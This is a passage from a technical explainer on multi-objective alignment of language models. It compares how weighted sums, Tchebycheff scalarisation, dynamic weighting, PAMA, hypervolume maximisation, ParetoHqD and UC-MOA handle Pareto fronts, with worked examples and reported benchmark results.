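- **Anchors.** This adds a bonus based on the gap between the current policy's expected return and a good solution found earlier. The gap is the same for every action in a given situation, so it doesn't show which action would close it.
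- **Nash weights.** This gives each objective a weight inversely proportional to its margin above a worst-case value. When the margin is small, a slight error in estimating it changes the weight a lot.
- **Selective nonlinearity.** This applies a nonlinear rule only while PPO isn't limiting the update. The objectives' influence then changes abruptly whenever an update crosses the limit.

Ambadkar and colleagues blame PPO's clipping, which stops rewarding a change once an action's probability has moved too far in one update. They argue that a clipping limit suited to fixed weights is unsuitable when the weights change with the data. The explanation is plausible, but they report no scores for these attempts. They leave Tchebycheff scalarisation for future work.

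Their log-sum-exp rule is also a poor substitute for Tchebycheff scalarisation. PPO's loss measures improvement during the current update and starts near zero for every objective when advantages are normalised, so it gives little indication of which objective has the largest shortfall overall. The failures are better evidence against applying nonlinear formulas to PPO's losses than against Tchebycheff scalarisation of returns.

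The method that worked kept the weighted sum but applied it after PPO's clipping instead of before. Suppose an action has an advantage of +1 on one objective and −0.9 on another. With equal weights, the combined advantage is +0.05. Because this is positive, clipping removes the action from the update if its probability has already risen past the clipping limit, along with the second objective's −0.9. Clipping each objective separately before weighting keeps the −0.9 in the update.

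On a two-objective humanoid robot, this change raised the hypervolume from 150,000 to 376,000 and expanded the front from a single point to a wide spread of points. The gains on two simpler robots were 6% and 25%. The method still optimises a weighted sum, so none of these gains came from reaching unsupported points. The optimiser can therefore cause a poor front that looks like a limitation of scalarisation.

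Yu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Tchebycheff scalarisation itself. They keep one harness for each of several evenly spaced weightings and replace it when a new version has a lower T. Their full system beat other ways of evolving harnesses by more than 10% on two secure-coding benchmarks. But better harnesses often improved functionality and security together, so Yu and colleagues don't attribute the gain to reaching dents in the front. They think the rule helps because it keeps directing the search at whichever objective is furthest behind. They say the margin also depends on other parts of the system, including separate edits for general and benchmark-specific features.

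### Changing the weights during training

Dynamic reward weighting, which Lu and colleagues used to shorten maths solutions without losing accuracy, has two versions. One uses hypervolume to encourage checkpoints that extend the front found so far, and the other adjusts the weights using the objectives' gradients.

Changing the weights doesn't by itself make B reachable. Consider an idealised training step that multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η r_w(y)) and rescales, where η is the step size. After n steps with weights w¹, …, wⁿ, each probability is proportional to

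π₀(y) exp( η Σ_t r_{wᵗ}(y) ) = π₀(y) exp( η n r_w̄(y) )

where π₀ is the starting policy and w̄ is the average of the weights used. The result is exactly the policy that training at the fixed weights w̄ would have given. At any w̄, at least one of A and C has a higher total than B, so B's probability shrinks towards zero as training continues.

In real training, the order of the weights can matter because a model learns only from the answers it samples and learns some objectives faster than others. The maths results are therefore still evidence of better optimisation, not of reaching unsupported points.

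He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, let the algorithm choose the weights instead of the user. Their method, PAMA, builds on an older technique that looks for the mixture of the objectives' gradients with the smallest length. If that length is zero, no small change to the model improves every objective at once, and the model is called Pareto stationary. Otherwise, following the mixture improves them all. Comparing full gradients is expensive when a model has billions of parameters, so PAMA works with the advantages, which are single numbers:

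minimise (c₁A₁ + … + c_M A_M)², with c_m ≥ 0 and Σ_m c_m = 1

The solution needs almost no computation. If all the advantages are positive, the smallest one gets all the weight. If some are positive and others negative, the mixture can be exactly zero. PAMA replaces negative advantages with zero before this step.

The formula resembles a worst-case rule for individual answers, but it can stop too early. Suppose each answer gets its own mixture and the model starts by giving A, B and C equally often. A and C are each below average on one objective, and B is slightly below average on both. Every answer then has at least one advantage set to zero, so the model doesn't change, even though giving B less often would improve both averages. He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, but their derivation leaves out the average over answers, which matters here.

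They tested PAMA on models with 125 million, 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. One objective was always longer answers, and the other was positive sentiment, humour or harmlessness. In their training curves, PAMA generally ended above a fixed weighted sum on both objectives. The gap was clearest for humour, where the weighted sum improved only length. As in the maths experiment, a lead on both objectives suggests better optimisation, though part of it may come from dropping negative advantages, a separate change to PPO. PAMA also takes no preference weights and is designed to find one point, so it can't replace a conditioned policy that users want to steer.

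### Training a set of policies for hypervolume

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (2024) trains several language-model policies together, without preference weights, to maximise the hypervolume of the whole set. Each policy contributes only the hypervolume that the others don't cover, which encourages the policies to spread out.

In the three-answer example, suppose there are two policies, each of which always gives a single answer. With the reference point r at (−0.1, −0.1), the best pair is B with either A or C, which has a hypervolume of 0.31, compared with 0.21 for A and C. With r at (−1, −1), A and C are best, at 3.00 compared with 2.56. Hypervolume maximisation can therefore find unsupported points, but whether it does depends on the reference point.

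If policies can mix answers, the best pair for the reference point r = (−0.1, −0.1) has returns of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), with a hypervolume of 0.48. Both are supported, so the benefit is now better spacing. Language models sample their answers, so this method should provide better spacing when it works with average returns. Users then choose from a finished set, which suits people who can't state their weights but offers less control than a conditioned policy.

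### Choosing training answers by direction

*ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) selects training data without a weighted sum. It scores the answers in a dataset on every objective and keeps those near the dataset's Pareto front. For each choice of preference weights, it draws a ray from the ideal reward point towards a compromise determined by the weights, and fine-tunes a separate model on the 100 answers closest to the ray. The models then generate new answers, and each is trained again on the 50 that best fit its ray.

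With two objectives on a common scale, the ray passes through the corners of the L-shaped Tchebycheff lines for the same weights, so it can point into a dent in the front. In the three-answer example, B is the closest answer to the ray when the helpfulness weight is between 0.27 and 0.73.

Gu and colleagues compared 11 such models with other methods on Llama-2 7B, using harmlessness and helpfulness as objectives. They counted an answer as collapsed if it repeated a short phrase more than three times or had fewer than five words.

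| Method | Hypervolume | Collapsed answers | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-weight policies (5 settings) | 0.378 | 35% | 2,273 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.361 | 31% | 924 |
| Multi-Objective Decoding | 0.355 | 50% | 924 |
| MODPO (5 settings) | 0.507 | 14% | 514 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.633 | 42% | 132 |
| ParetoHqD | 0.753 | 7% | 56 |

The gains are large, but most can't come from unsupported points, because Gu and colleagues describe the front of this dataset as convex. Some of the baselines also seem poorly optimised. In theory, MODPO and per-weight reinforcement learning reach the same policy at the same weights, yet their hypervolumes were 0.507 and 0.378 respectively. Reinforcement learning also made the model collapse on more answers than an untrained Llama-2 7B, which collapsed on 19%.

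An ablation separates the effect of how the data is selected from the effect of how much is used. Fine-tuning on all the data gave a collapse rate of 36%. Using only a small set with the highest weighted sums reduced it to 6.7%, and selecting the set with the ray instead reduced it to 6.1%. Nearly all of the reduction therefore came from using a small, high-quality dataset. The ray also produced a more varied front, even on the convex data, because different weights selected more distinct sets of answers.

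Gu and colleagues tested the effect of dents directly by building a subset of the data with a concave region. Weighted sums selected no answers from that region, but the rays did, and the resulting models covered more of the front. This is evidence that a different rule can recover compromises that a weighted sum discards. However, the researchers had to construct the dent, and it was in the scores of individual answers, so the result doesn't show that the average returns of language models have dents.

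The selection also compares answers to different prompts. A reward model learns to compare answers to the same prompt, so its scores may not be comparable across prompts. Some answers may lie near the front only because answers to their prompts tend to score high.

### When the spread of outcomes matters

In *UC-MOA*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately score individual answers. They build a library of nonlinear utility functions. Each function turns an answer's rewards into one number, which never decreases when a reward goes up. They label each training answer with the function under which it ranks highest relative to other answers, and train the model to write answers that fit the label. Users can state preference weights or rate a few examples, and the system picks the best-matching function.

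Cheng and colleagues aim for distributional Pareto-optimality, which compares the whole spread of a policy's outcomes instead of only the averages. By this standard, a coin toss between A and C doesn't dominate always giving B, even though its averages are higher, because half its answers score zero on helpfulness and the other half score zero on harmlessness. B is then a legitimate target, and we can select it by maximising a utility such as the lower of the two scores plus a small multiple of their sum. The guarantee applies to policies that maximise one of the utilities, but UC-MOA may not reach that maximum because it trains by imitating labelled answers. Its library of utilities can also serve a user well only if one of them is close to what that user wants.
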